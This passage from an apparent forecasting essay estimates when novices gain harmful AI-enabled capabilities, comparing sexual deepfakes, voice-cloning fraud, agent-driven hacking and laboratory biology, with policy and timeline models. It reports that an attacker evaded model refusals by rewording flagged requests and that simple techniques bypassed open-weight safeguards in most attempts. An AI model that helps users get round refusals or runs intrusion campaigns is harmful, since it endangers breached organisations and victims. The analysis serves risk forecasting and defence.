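Sudden breaks in a trend are a separate problem. Farmer and Lafond found that such breaks occur but are not large or common enough to ruin forecasts. However, their data are mostly yearly costs of established products. On 1 August 2022 there were no celebrity files for the first popular open-weight image model, because the public did not yet have the model. By the end of 2024 Hawkins and colleagues could count more than 34,000 files tagged "Celebrity" on one site. A curve fitted to a series of zeros could not have predicted this growth,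 and its start date depended on one company's decision to release the model. A forecaster could have handled this only by writing two forecasts, one with an open release and one without, and assigning a probability to each.

The last objection is that extrapolating only from technologies that got cheaper produces false alarms, because it leads forecasters to expect every technology to get cheaper. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs showed no statistically significant fall. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, and for decades experts had forecast its costs too low by a factor of about three.

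The remaining-steps method also produces false alarms, even in this field. In June 2018 it would have identified collecting pictures and training networks as chores that FakeApp's developer was eager to remove. People on MrDeepFakes were still doing both for elaborate face-swapped videos in late 2023. The method was right about still pictures but would have been wrong about these videos for at least five years.

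### What a careful forecaster could have known

In June 2018 a careful forecaster could have known that the low bar would fall before the high bar, and that still pictures would come before video. The forecaster could also have seen the likely route, a network that a developer trained once and that then worked on anyone's photograph. The research was public, the software was free and the demand was obvious. The forecaster could reasonably have put the chance of a cheap one-photograph product by the end of 2020 above one half, and should not have waited for the cost of face swapping to fall gradually to $10.

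By December 2019 there was enough evidence to reject the rising trend. Cole had reported in June that face swaps, which once took hundreds of images and days of processing, now took a handful of images and a few hours. The Chinese app had shown that a company could let users do the whole process by pressing one button. Lee's two weeks reflected the work needed to make a good custom video with the older method. A forecaster who had asked what each attempt was for would not have treated them as a single trend.

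Simple methods could not have forecast the exact dates. DeepNude appeared when it did partly because one programmer was short of money. People who followed the technology closely were also surprised by its speed. A week after the Chinese app came out, a developer wrote in Imaginative Universal's *TCSG Leadership Conference and Deepfakes* that making a deepfake on a phone in under 30 seconds had "seemed a remote possibility" a year earlier. The date of the high bar was even harder to forecast, because it depended on progress in general image models that had barely begun in 2018, and on whether the companies that owned those models would let the public use them on photographs of real people.

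## Whether the pattern carries over to fraud, hacking and biology

Sexual deepfakes became easy to make partly for reasons that apply to most software and partly for reasons specific to pictures. A forecaster applying the case to another capability needs to know which of those reasons hold there too. Eight features seem to have mattered.

Six features of sexual deepfakes made the work of producing them easy to automate. The product is wholly digital, so a program can carry out every step. The maker can judge the result at a glance and try again at almost no cost, and even a poor result can do harm. The work needs no physical materials and little of the hands-on knowledge that people learn through practice and find hard to write down. The other two features are large demand, which gave people a reason to build products, and open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

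Quick retries can greatly improve a beginner's chance of success. Suppose a job has five steps and a beginner gets each one right 60% of the time. A complete attempt then succeeds 0.6⁵ = 7.8% of the time. Someone who can make ten attempts in an hour has a 55% chance of at least one success, while someone with time for only two has a 15% chance. The extra attempts help only if the beginner can recognise a success.

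| Feature | Sexual deepfakes | Voice-cloning fraud | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly digital product | Yes | The voice, but not always the payment | Yes | No |
| Result easy to judge | Yes | Yes, by ear | Usually, since access works or fails | Often only with laboratory tests |
| Free retries | Yes | Yes for the clip, one or two per victim | Many, until a defender notices | No, each can take days |
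| Tolerance of poor quality | High | Fairly high | Low for one target, high across many | Low |
| No physical materials | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Little hands-on knowledge | Yes | Yes | Increasingly | No |
| Large demand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very small for harmful use |
| Useful open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Yes, somewhat behind the best | For advice, not for bench work |

The entries are judgements, and adding up each column would be a mistake because the skill threshold depends on the hardest task left to the user. One missing feature can therefore outweigh seven that are present. The list also comes from a single case in which all eight features were present, so it cannot show which were necessary for the threshold to fall.

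### Voice cloning and impersonation fraud

The amount of recorded speech needed to copy a voice fell early. Adobe demonstrated a prototype in November 2016 that needed about 20 minutes. In April 2017 Lyrebird, a Canadian start-up, said one minute was enough, and in February 2018 researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported imitating voices from less than four seconds. This 300-fold fall in 15 months had little practical effect at the time because the imitations still sounded artificial. A much more natural system that Microsoft announced in January 2023 needed three seconds, hardly less than Baidu's.

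Voice cloning needed less skill once companies packaged it as a product, as happened with pictures. The commercial service that Mollick used in February 2023 needed only a minute or two of speech. In March 2025 the testing organisation Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no effective safeguard against copying someone without permission. Users could get a clone for little or no money.

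In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that listeners thought a clone and a real recording came from the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a cloned voice as synthetic about 60% of the time. By the standards used here for pictures, the clones easily passed the low bar for recognisability but fell somewhat short of fooling most listeners. However, the listeners did not know the speakers and had been told to expect synthetic voices, whereas a parent who gets a frightening call knows their child's voice and isn't expecting a clone.

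Criminals appear to have used voice cloning before it was easy. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that a caller imitating a chief executive had persuaded a British energy company to transfer €220,000. The insurer attributed the voice to AI, but nobody published a recording that would confirm it. By May 2025 such attempts were common enough for the FBI to warn the public that someone had been impersonating senior US officials since April, using text messages and AI-generated voice messages. In July The Washington Post reported that an impostor imitating Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. Officials told reporters that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

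That failure illustrates how fraud differs from imagery. The person who makes a sexual deepfake decides whether it is good enough, whereas a fraudster needs the victim to believe the lie, act on it and send money that the fraudster can keep. Voice-cloning software takes over only one of these tasks. Fraudsters can make up for a low success rate by calling more people. If one call in a hundred works, a hundred calls have a 63% chance of producing at least one payment. Calling someone else is a kind of free retry, although fraudsters usually get only one attempt per victim.

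Forecasters also need to know the uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Fraudsters were impersonating grandchildren and company directors by telephone long before they could copy a voice, so a call that succeeded with a cloned voice might have succeeded without one. There is good evidence that an unskilled person can copy a voice, but much weaker evidence on how many more people have lost money as a result.

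### Hacking before and after agents

The best evidence on beginners comes from a trial that RAND, an American research organisation, ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave 157 people of different skill levels a series of hacking challenges on practice systems and let half of the participants use leading chatbots (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*).

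AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed any of the three full attacks. On the easiest one, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and five for technical participants, but most of the estimates were not statistically significant. Almost everyone failed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. Refusals also hindered the participants who had AI. Half of them met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages.

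The result was out of date within months. In April 2026, members of the same team gave the challenges to AI agents, which run commands themselves instead of telling a person what to type. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agents solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The people in the trial had been given eight hours. The researchers gave the agents instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and otherwise only dealt with processes that had stopped responding.

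This looks a lot like the step from FakeApp to DeepNude. With a chatbot, the user had to carry out the advice, notice what had gone wrong and ask a sensible question about it, while an agent did all three. But the models had also improved, so the comparison can't separate the effect of packaging from the effect of a more capable model. Security researchers, not novices, gave the instructions in the second test, so their success doesn't prove that a beginner would have known what to ask for.

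Two real campaigns partly fill this gap. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026) describes one that Amazon's security staff attributed to one or more Russian-speaking criminals with limited technical ability. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the campaign broke into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day. It used commercial AI services to help carry out well-known techniques on a large scale.

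The other campaign is much better documented. The research group OALABS recovered more than 1,000 AI agent sessions from a server a hacker had used, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). He often gave only vague instructions and let the agent work out the rest. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) adds that he was careless enough to edit his CV on the same server, which revealed his name. The two models he used flagged only ten requests in total, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request.

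Both attackers could set up and run a campaign from remote machines, so neither was unskilled in the sense used here. Investigators inferred their skill from the traces they left, but an expert in a hurry may also write vague instructions. Careless attackers are easier to catch and study, which makes them look more typical than they are. Nobody knows how many people tried the same thing and failed. Still, the cases show that people well below professional level can now do serious damage, and that they could do it with models that were no longer the best available by the time the reports came out.

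### Restricting the best hacking models

Companies that ran image editors on their own servers could refuse to serve someone, a barrier that downloadable programs lacked. Anthropic used the same barrier for a model with hacking capabilities, Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy institute IAPS, Anthropic limited the model to a few major technology companies so that they could use it to secure their software.

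AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in simulated attacks that take many steps. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that, a month after the early alarm, it looked exaggerated to many security specialists. Tests are better evidence of what a model can do than a quiet month when criminals can't use it.

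*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits known flaws, and Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding new ones. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May, but these organisations were also spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily audited free program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

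Someone extrapolating AI hacking ability would have underestimated its growth twice in six months, even with far better data than anyone had on deepfakes. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this ability was doubling every eight months and revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026). Over a year, the first rate gives a 2.8-fold increase and the second a 5.9-fold increase. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster rate.

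Restriction works only while nobody else releases something similar, and open-weight models are improving quickly. Uren cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026. The evaluators found it competitive with the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models of the time on structured security tasks, but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren expects a later version that is better at programming to improve at some security tasks too. If so, a developer can make a model more useful to hackers without intending to. The safeguards on open-weight models are also easy to remove.

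Uren argues that routine hacking no longer requires the best models, and that the man who breached 14 companies could have done the same with an open-weight model on his own computer. Nobody has tested this by rerunning the hacker's campaign. The claim is plausible, because CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found the open-weight GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, one of the two models the hacker used. Uren doesn't think open-weight models can yet run a whole campaign unaided.

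Hacking also differs from imagery because the target can change. A company can repair the flaw that let an attacker in, and if AI finds flaws faster, defenders can repair more of them before anyone exploits them. A woman whose photographs are online has no equivalent defence. In the notation used earlier, the quality bar *q* for hacking rises as defences improve, so the skill threshold could stay level or rise while attackers' tools get better. The practice systems in the RAND studies had no active defences, so the agents' results apply best to neglected, unmonitored systems, of which there are a great many.

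### A laboratory trial with novices

Biology lacks most of the features on the checklist. In describing its own laboratory research, OpenAI says that AI has made the most visible progress in fields such as mathematics, where people can check an idea without a physical experiment, while most advances in biology depend on experiments.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of beginners, run in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading chatbots from three companies, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that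 represent steps in making a virus. The main measure, fixed in advance, was the share who completed all three core tasks. Staff judged the samples without knowing who had used AI.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Cell culture, people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

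The two groups differ by one person on the main measure. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 3% to 14% without AI and 2% to 13% with it. Both are far below the 50% success rate that the resolution criteria for deepfakes require.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the tasks, leading at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. The trial is therefore consistent with a moderate benefit but makes a very large one unlikely.

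Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain any materials, and did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project, all of which made the work easier. It was harder in other ways because they could not ask an expert or study at home. Half of the participants came from biological fields, so they ranked a little above an unskilled actor even though few had done practical work.

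AI helps beginners far more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on written questions and programming tasks in biology. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, notes that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the laboratory trial could use o3, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

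### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The usual explanation for such results is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't easily put into words. The classic example is *The TEA Set* (1974), a study by the sociologist Harry Collins of laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None of those he investigated had succeeded using published papers alone, and all needed contact with someone who had already built one. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues similarly that state weapons programmes struggled despite large budgets because much of the skill belonged to established teams and was hard to transfer.

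Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, object in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers very different things, including expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't, muscle memory, and knowledge divided among the members of a group. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks but needs years to learn to diagnose unfamiliar failures. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

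Hong and colleagues' results partly support both sides. More than half of the internet-only group managed cell culture within eight weeks, although experts had expected it to be hard for beginners because it depends on manual skill and a trained eye. That supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. But basic skills were not enough for the whole sequence, which more than nine in ten participants failed to complete.

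*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later reanalysis, found that many of those failures began with choices that participants could make entirely on a computer. In one core task, they had to choose components and a method. The original study recorded 56 of the 60 people with AI who got that far as having requested the right components. Their notebooks showed that many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right components and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

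The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 12 of 29, or 41%, instead of 12 of 56, or 21%. If all 60 had received correct advice and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who made the right choice may also have been more careful. The reanalysis also covers only one of the three core tasks, but it does show that chatbot errors were part of the barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these errors. New models can remove this part of the barrier, but people still need practice to improve their manual skills.

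In September 2026 Anthropic described five worrying uses of its Claude chatbot for biological research, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that all five involved scientists. A company is more likely to notice requests from people who know what to ask for, so these cases are weak evidence of how many beginners are trying. They do suggest, though, that AI may matter first for people who already have the practical skills.

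### How the biology forecasts fared

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's estimate for 2028 as 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a difficult troubleshooting test.

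Most of them did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030. o3 had reached it by April 2025, more than five years earlier than they forecast. Champandard, Grotto and Li made the opposite error about deepfakes, expecting convincing fakes years before they arrived.

In a second survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how beginners would do in the laboratory trial before the result was known. Thirty of them were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

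| Group | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median respondent expected AI to more than double the success rate. The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, although there were only 17 of them, perhaps because people forget how hard a skill was to learn after years of practice. Experts had underestimated how soon AI would answer difficult questions and overestimated how much the answers would help a beginner. Someone who had used the test score to measure danger would have combined both mistakes.

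The estimates of epidemic risk did not follow the test score either. By the time of the second survey, o3 had met the condition that forecasters in the first survey expected to raise the risk to 1.5%, but the median respondent still put the risk at 0.3%, and at 0.2% after learning the trial's result. The two surveys used different people and slightly different definitions, so this is not a strict test. It suggests that forecasters overestimate how much a milestone will alarm them, or that they had decided this one meant less than they had thought.

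### Is imagery typical or the easiest case?

The strong reading of the deepfake case is that every harmful capability will follow the same pattern. Chan comes close to this view in *AI risks from non-state actors*. He lists deepfakes, phishing, hacking and biological weapons together as dangers, and he thinks AI can help unsophisticated groups develop such weapons "at an expert level". The opposite reading is that imagery was the easiest possible case, so its history exaggerates the danger elsewhere.

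Chan's reading assumes that software will keep taking over expert work. The evidence from hacking supports this premise well, since in April 2026 agents took less than an hour on challenges that almost everyone had failed in a trial that ended in January. The reading also assumes that restrictions on the best models will eventually fail, which looks likely for routine hacking given the progress of open-weight models. The strong reading also assumes that users can put a model's knowledge into practice. This is increasingly true of work on a computer, because the model can do the work itself, but it was false of laboratory work in 2025.

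Biology lacks the features that made deepfakes so easy, as people who call imagery the easiest case point out, but there is less reason to think the gap will last. Some of the difficulty in the laboratory trial came from bad advice, which has already improved. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for chatbots connected to equipment that automates laboratory work. The small demand for biological weapons also offers less protection than it appears to. xAI did not need a market for sexual deepfakes to build an image editor that could make them, and researchers and drug companies have strong reasons of their own to pay for laboratory automation.

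Hacking counts against the easiest-case argument more directly. It had long required training, and a single error can ruin an attack, yet the skill needed has fallen quickly. Its clearest similarities to imagery are that software can do the whole job and the result is easy to check. If these features matter more than the others on the list, forecasters should expect the skill needed to fall fast wherever both are present and be much more cautious where either is missing. Three comparisons are too few to establish this, particularly since people chose to study fraud, hacking and biology because they were already worried about them.

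Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the same collection of essays, argues that the danger depends on context as well as capability, for example on how well anyone supervises laboratories and access to materials. Context also affects what success rate a forecaster should count as crossing the threshold. A 50% rate is sensible for sexual deepfakes, where the harm comes from very large numbers of people making them, but it is too high for a capability that could kill thousands after one success. If one determined novice in twenty could complete a whole dangerous project, twenty of them would produce one success on average, so a low success rate is not automatically reassuring. The 5% in the laboratory trial is not an estimate of that rate, because participants had a stocked laboratory and never had to join the tasks together.

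Repeating the laboratory trial with newer models would help show whether the main obstacle was wrong advice from chatbots or a lack of practical skill. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks if the trial took place in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If wrong advice was the main obstacle, the actual share in a 2026 trial should be well above 7%. If it stayed near 5% with chatbots that no longer made those mistakes, a lack of practical skill would be the likelier explanation, and the history of deepfakes would be a poor guide to biology for some time.

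## Turning the estimate into warning time

A forecast of when amateurs will gain a harmful capability is useful only if it leaves other people time to prepare. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an adaptation buffer. It runs from a capability's first demonstration in the most advanced models until the capability is widely available. During the buffer, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do.

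About 20 months passed between the first Reddit posts of sexual deepfakes in November 2017 and the opening of the chat bot in July 2019. The US Congress did not use this warning time, and the Take It Down Act became law almost six years after the bot opened.

### Restricting access or preparing for its spread

Toner is answering an argument, common among people who work on AI safety, that sufficiently capable AI must be kept away from nearly everyone because it could help someone attack a power grid or release a new biological weapon. On this view, some people would try, existing defences would not reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions.

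Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for this policy, which they call nonproliferation. They would track advanced chips, secure the parameters of dangerous models, and add safeguards that make models less helpful to attackers.

Toner accepts the danger but thinks the policy can't work for long, because it treats a fixed-capability target like a frontier target. A frontier target moves with the best models, and governments can plausibly limit who builds those because training them takes enormous computing clusters. A fixed-capability target, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, stays the same while the cost of reaching it keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching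 anyone who owned a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner still favours short delays, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while, because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasting also lengthens it by letting people start preparing earlier. Defenders could use the time to help power grid operators improve their security, or to screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment.

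Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short to prevent a catastrophe if AI advances very fast or if adapting is very hard. This is the best reply Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have, but it supports gaining more time and doesn't make permanent restriction any more feasible. Toner has also found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a year or two of delay.

### How falling costs wear down a restriction

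Sytsma (2026) turns this into an economic model in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a report for RAND. People and organisations seek a capability when its value to them exceeds the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more of them seek it, but the number the authorities are willing to allow stays the same. The authorities have to stop everyone else, which can eventually take more resources than they have, even if they never relax a rule.

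Suppose 20 organisations want a capability today and the authorities accept all of them. The authorities can police another 300. The number of organisations that want the capability doubles whenever its cost halves, so after four halvings 320 want it and the authorities have reached their limit. If the cost halves every six months, that takes two years.

A control that multiplies the cost by *k* delays this by

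*H* · log₂ *k*,

where *H* is the halving time. A chip export rule that made the capability four times as expensive would therefore buy one more year in this example. Doubling the number of organisations the authorities can police would buy about six months.

Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar tools give governments a limited period, which they should use to focus on the other things an attacker needs. In biology, these include materials and laboratories, which may stay scarce after the models are widely available. Sexual deepfakes need very little besides the software and a photograph, so enforcers could act only on payments, advertising and places to publish.

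### How far open-weight models are behind

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It had previously estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months for open-weight models of any size. Models that run on one card are also open-weight, so the 22-month end looks too long if the newer estimate is right. But small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests, so their real lag may be longer than their scores suggest.

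More recent figures are shorter. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months on its general index of capabilities, and then at four months for the period since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the release of each major model's weights and the earlier release of the first public closed model with an equal score. Several leading models were roughly two to six months behind at release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on 3 December, was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, because this kind of lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The calculation leaves out models that companies have built but not released.

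The choice of test can double the measured lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can prepare for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

General ability also doesn't reliably predict hacking ability. Raschka puts Kimi K3, released in July 2026, 95 days behind on general ability, but UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly assessed it as significantly below the frontier at hacking. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result on any of 41 exploit-building tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20.

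For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### Training costs and users' costs

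These lags partly reflect how quickly training gets cheaper. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, which makes long trends hard to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined many benchmarks into one scale and used it to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so that the same performance needs a sixth of the computing. At that rate, a thousandfold fall takes

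ln 1000 / ln 6 ≈ 3.9 years.

If computing power per dollar also doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues reported, the dollar cost falls a thousandfold in about 3.2 years.

An earlier paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found a much slower rate. The computing needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. At that rate, a thousandfold fall would take about 13 years. The two studies cover different tasks and periods, but a forecaster who used only one of the rates could be wrong by almost a decade about when a thousandfold fall would happen.

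A user's costs can fall much faster than either rate. When a developer releases a model's weights, everyone else can use the model that day without paying to train one. Running costs can also fall suddenly. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for a closed model and $6.12 for an open one released four months later, a fall of about 2.5-fold. In another pair, released five months apart, the cost fell about 45-fold, from $12.50 to $0.28. These differences partly reflect how different companies set their prices.

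Costs can also fall more slowly for users than for developers. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. Even heavily compressed, it needs more than 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than a gaming graphics card has, so most people would have to rent computing power or pay a service to run it.

Preparation can cost more than running the model. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack a web browser by studying fixes that the browser's maker had published but not yet sent to users. The model succeeded against all six versions they tried, at about $1,000 each. But the researchers spent more than $100,000 on computing in total, including building a realistic test environment and running preliminary experiments. A similar effort against another browser failed. If someone sold a finished system to 100 customers,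 each customer's share of the $100,000 would be $1,000.

### A worked forecast

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on software by itself. A forecaster at that time could have added up the lags to estimate when an unskilled person would have the same capability.

We can use Epoch AI's range of 5 to 22 months to estimate when an open-weight equivalent will appear, and the history of image software to estimate how long packaging will take. Image software took between 5 and 32 months to go from public code or weights to a service that anyone could use from a phone or browser.

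| Step | Early end | Late end |
|---|---|---|
| Capability first shown | April 2026 | April 2026 |
| Open-weight equivalent, 5 to 22 months later | September 2026 | February 2028 |
| Service for unskilled people, 5 to 32 months after that | February 2027 | October 2030 |
| Extra time for safeguards: none | February 2027 | October 2030 |

The forecast allows no extra time for safeguards because nobody has shown that they delay a determined user of an open-weight model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past that model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues met no refusals in their browser experiments.

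Part of this forecast has already come true. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and on 29 September Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". By that standard, the open-weight equivalent appeared at the start of the forecast range.

The answer is different under a stricter standard. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, at finding flaws, but scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0% at exploiting them. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an open model. By Barry's lag of six to seven months, GLM-5.3, launched in August, matches the frontier of January or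 February, shortly before Mythos Preview. Because the answer depends on the test, a forecaster should have decided in April which tests to use.

If we accept the lenient standard, the packaging range now runs from February 2027 to May 2029.

### Widening the range

The history of sexual deepfakes suggests that even this range is too narrow. The packaging times come from only three techniques, so there is about an even chance that the next technique's time will fall outside their range. A forecaster should therefore put about half the probability between February 2027 and May 2029, a quarter before, and a quarter after, with the last quarter including the possibility that it never happens.

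The early dates are more likely for hacking than for a typical case, because AI agents are already on sale. A seller could connect one to an open-weight model without first inventing a new kind of product.

The range widens further because the date depends on how good the result must be. An unskilled person could make a recognisable sexual deepfake almost six years before they could make a convincing one. The equivalent difference in hacking is between breaking into a neglected computer and breaking into a well-defended company, and the two need separate forecasts. The dates above are more plausible for neglected computers, because AISI's simulated networks, like RAND's practice systems, have no active defenders.

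The April capability came about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's hacking index, but GLM-5.3 still arrived early. A forecaster who had added time only to the late end of the range would have widened it in the wrong direction. Adding seven months there would have been reasonable at the time, since competitors might have needed longer to match an unusual jump.

Wide availability does not bring all the harm at once. Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had been public from April, because little seemed to change in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. After a wave of serious flaws came to light in October, he largely stood by this but was nervous about it (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026). Many of those disclosures come from defenders, who had used the buffer well in at least one way. Anthropic's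 partners found more than 10,000 flaws with early access to its model, though nobody knows how many attacks that prevented.

### Indicators to watch

Forecasters can update these dates as evidence appears. They would expect public code first, then a tutorial for beginners, a paid service, a novice succeeding in a controlled test and, finally, victims who are not public figures. Sexual deepfakes only partly followed that order.

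| Indicator | Date for sexual deepfakes | Time from the low bar, July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Public code | November 2016 for image-to-image networks, November 2017 for face swapping | 32 and 20 months before |
| Instructions a beginner could follow | By March 2018 | 16 months before |
| Paid product | March or June 2019 | Up to 4 months before |
| Novices succeed in a controlled test | April 2023 | 45 months after |
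| Private victims | First cases by February 2018, large numbers documented in October 2020 | 17 months before, 15 months after |

Public code and instructions for beginners both appeared early enough for a legislature to act. Code gave the longest warning but would produce the most false alarms, since most published techniques never become products. Instructions are a better sign, because people write them only if they believe beginners want to use the technique.

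DeepNude gave at most four months' warning of the low bar. That was enough time for an app store or a payment company to change its rules, but far too little to pass a new law. It gave six years' warning of the high bar.

The first cases involving private victims were a useful warning, but forecasters could easily have misread them. Skilled makers were already targeting people they knew, so these cases showed who would suffer once the tools spread, but not that beginners could use them. The large numbers reported in 2020 showed that beginners could, but they came more than a year too late to serve as a warning.

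Nobody ran a controlled deepfake test until much too late for the low bar. A hacking test could still come in time. Open-weight models are already available, and a low-skilled attacker has breached 14 companies using closed models, but no published trial seems to have asked true novices to direct an agent built on an open-weight model. RAND already has suitable practice systems, and its agents needed less than $20 to complete the challenges, so running such a trial every few months would cost little compared with the damage it could warn about.
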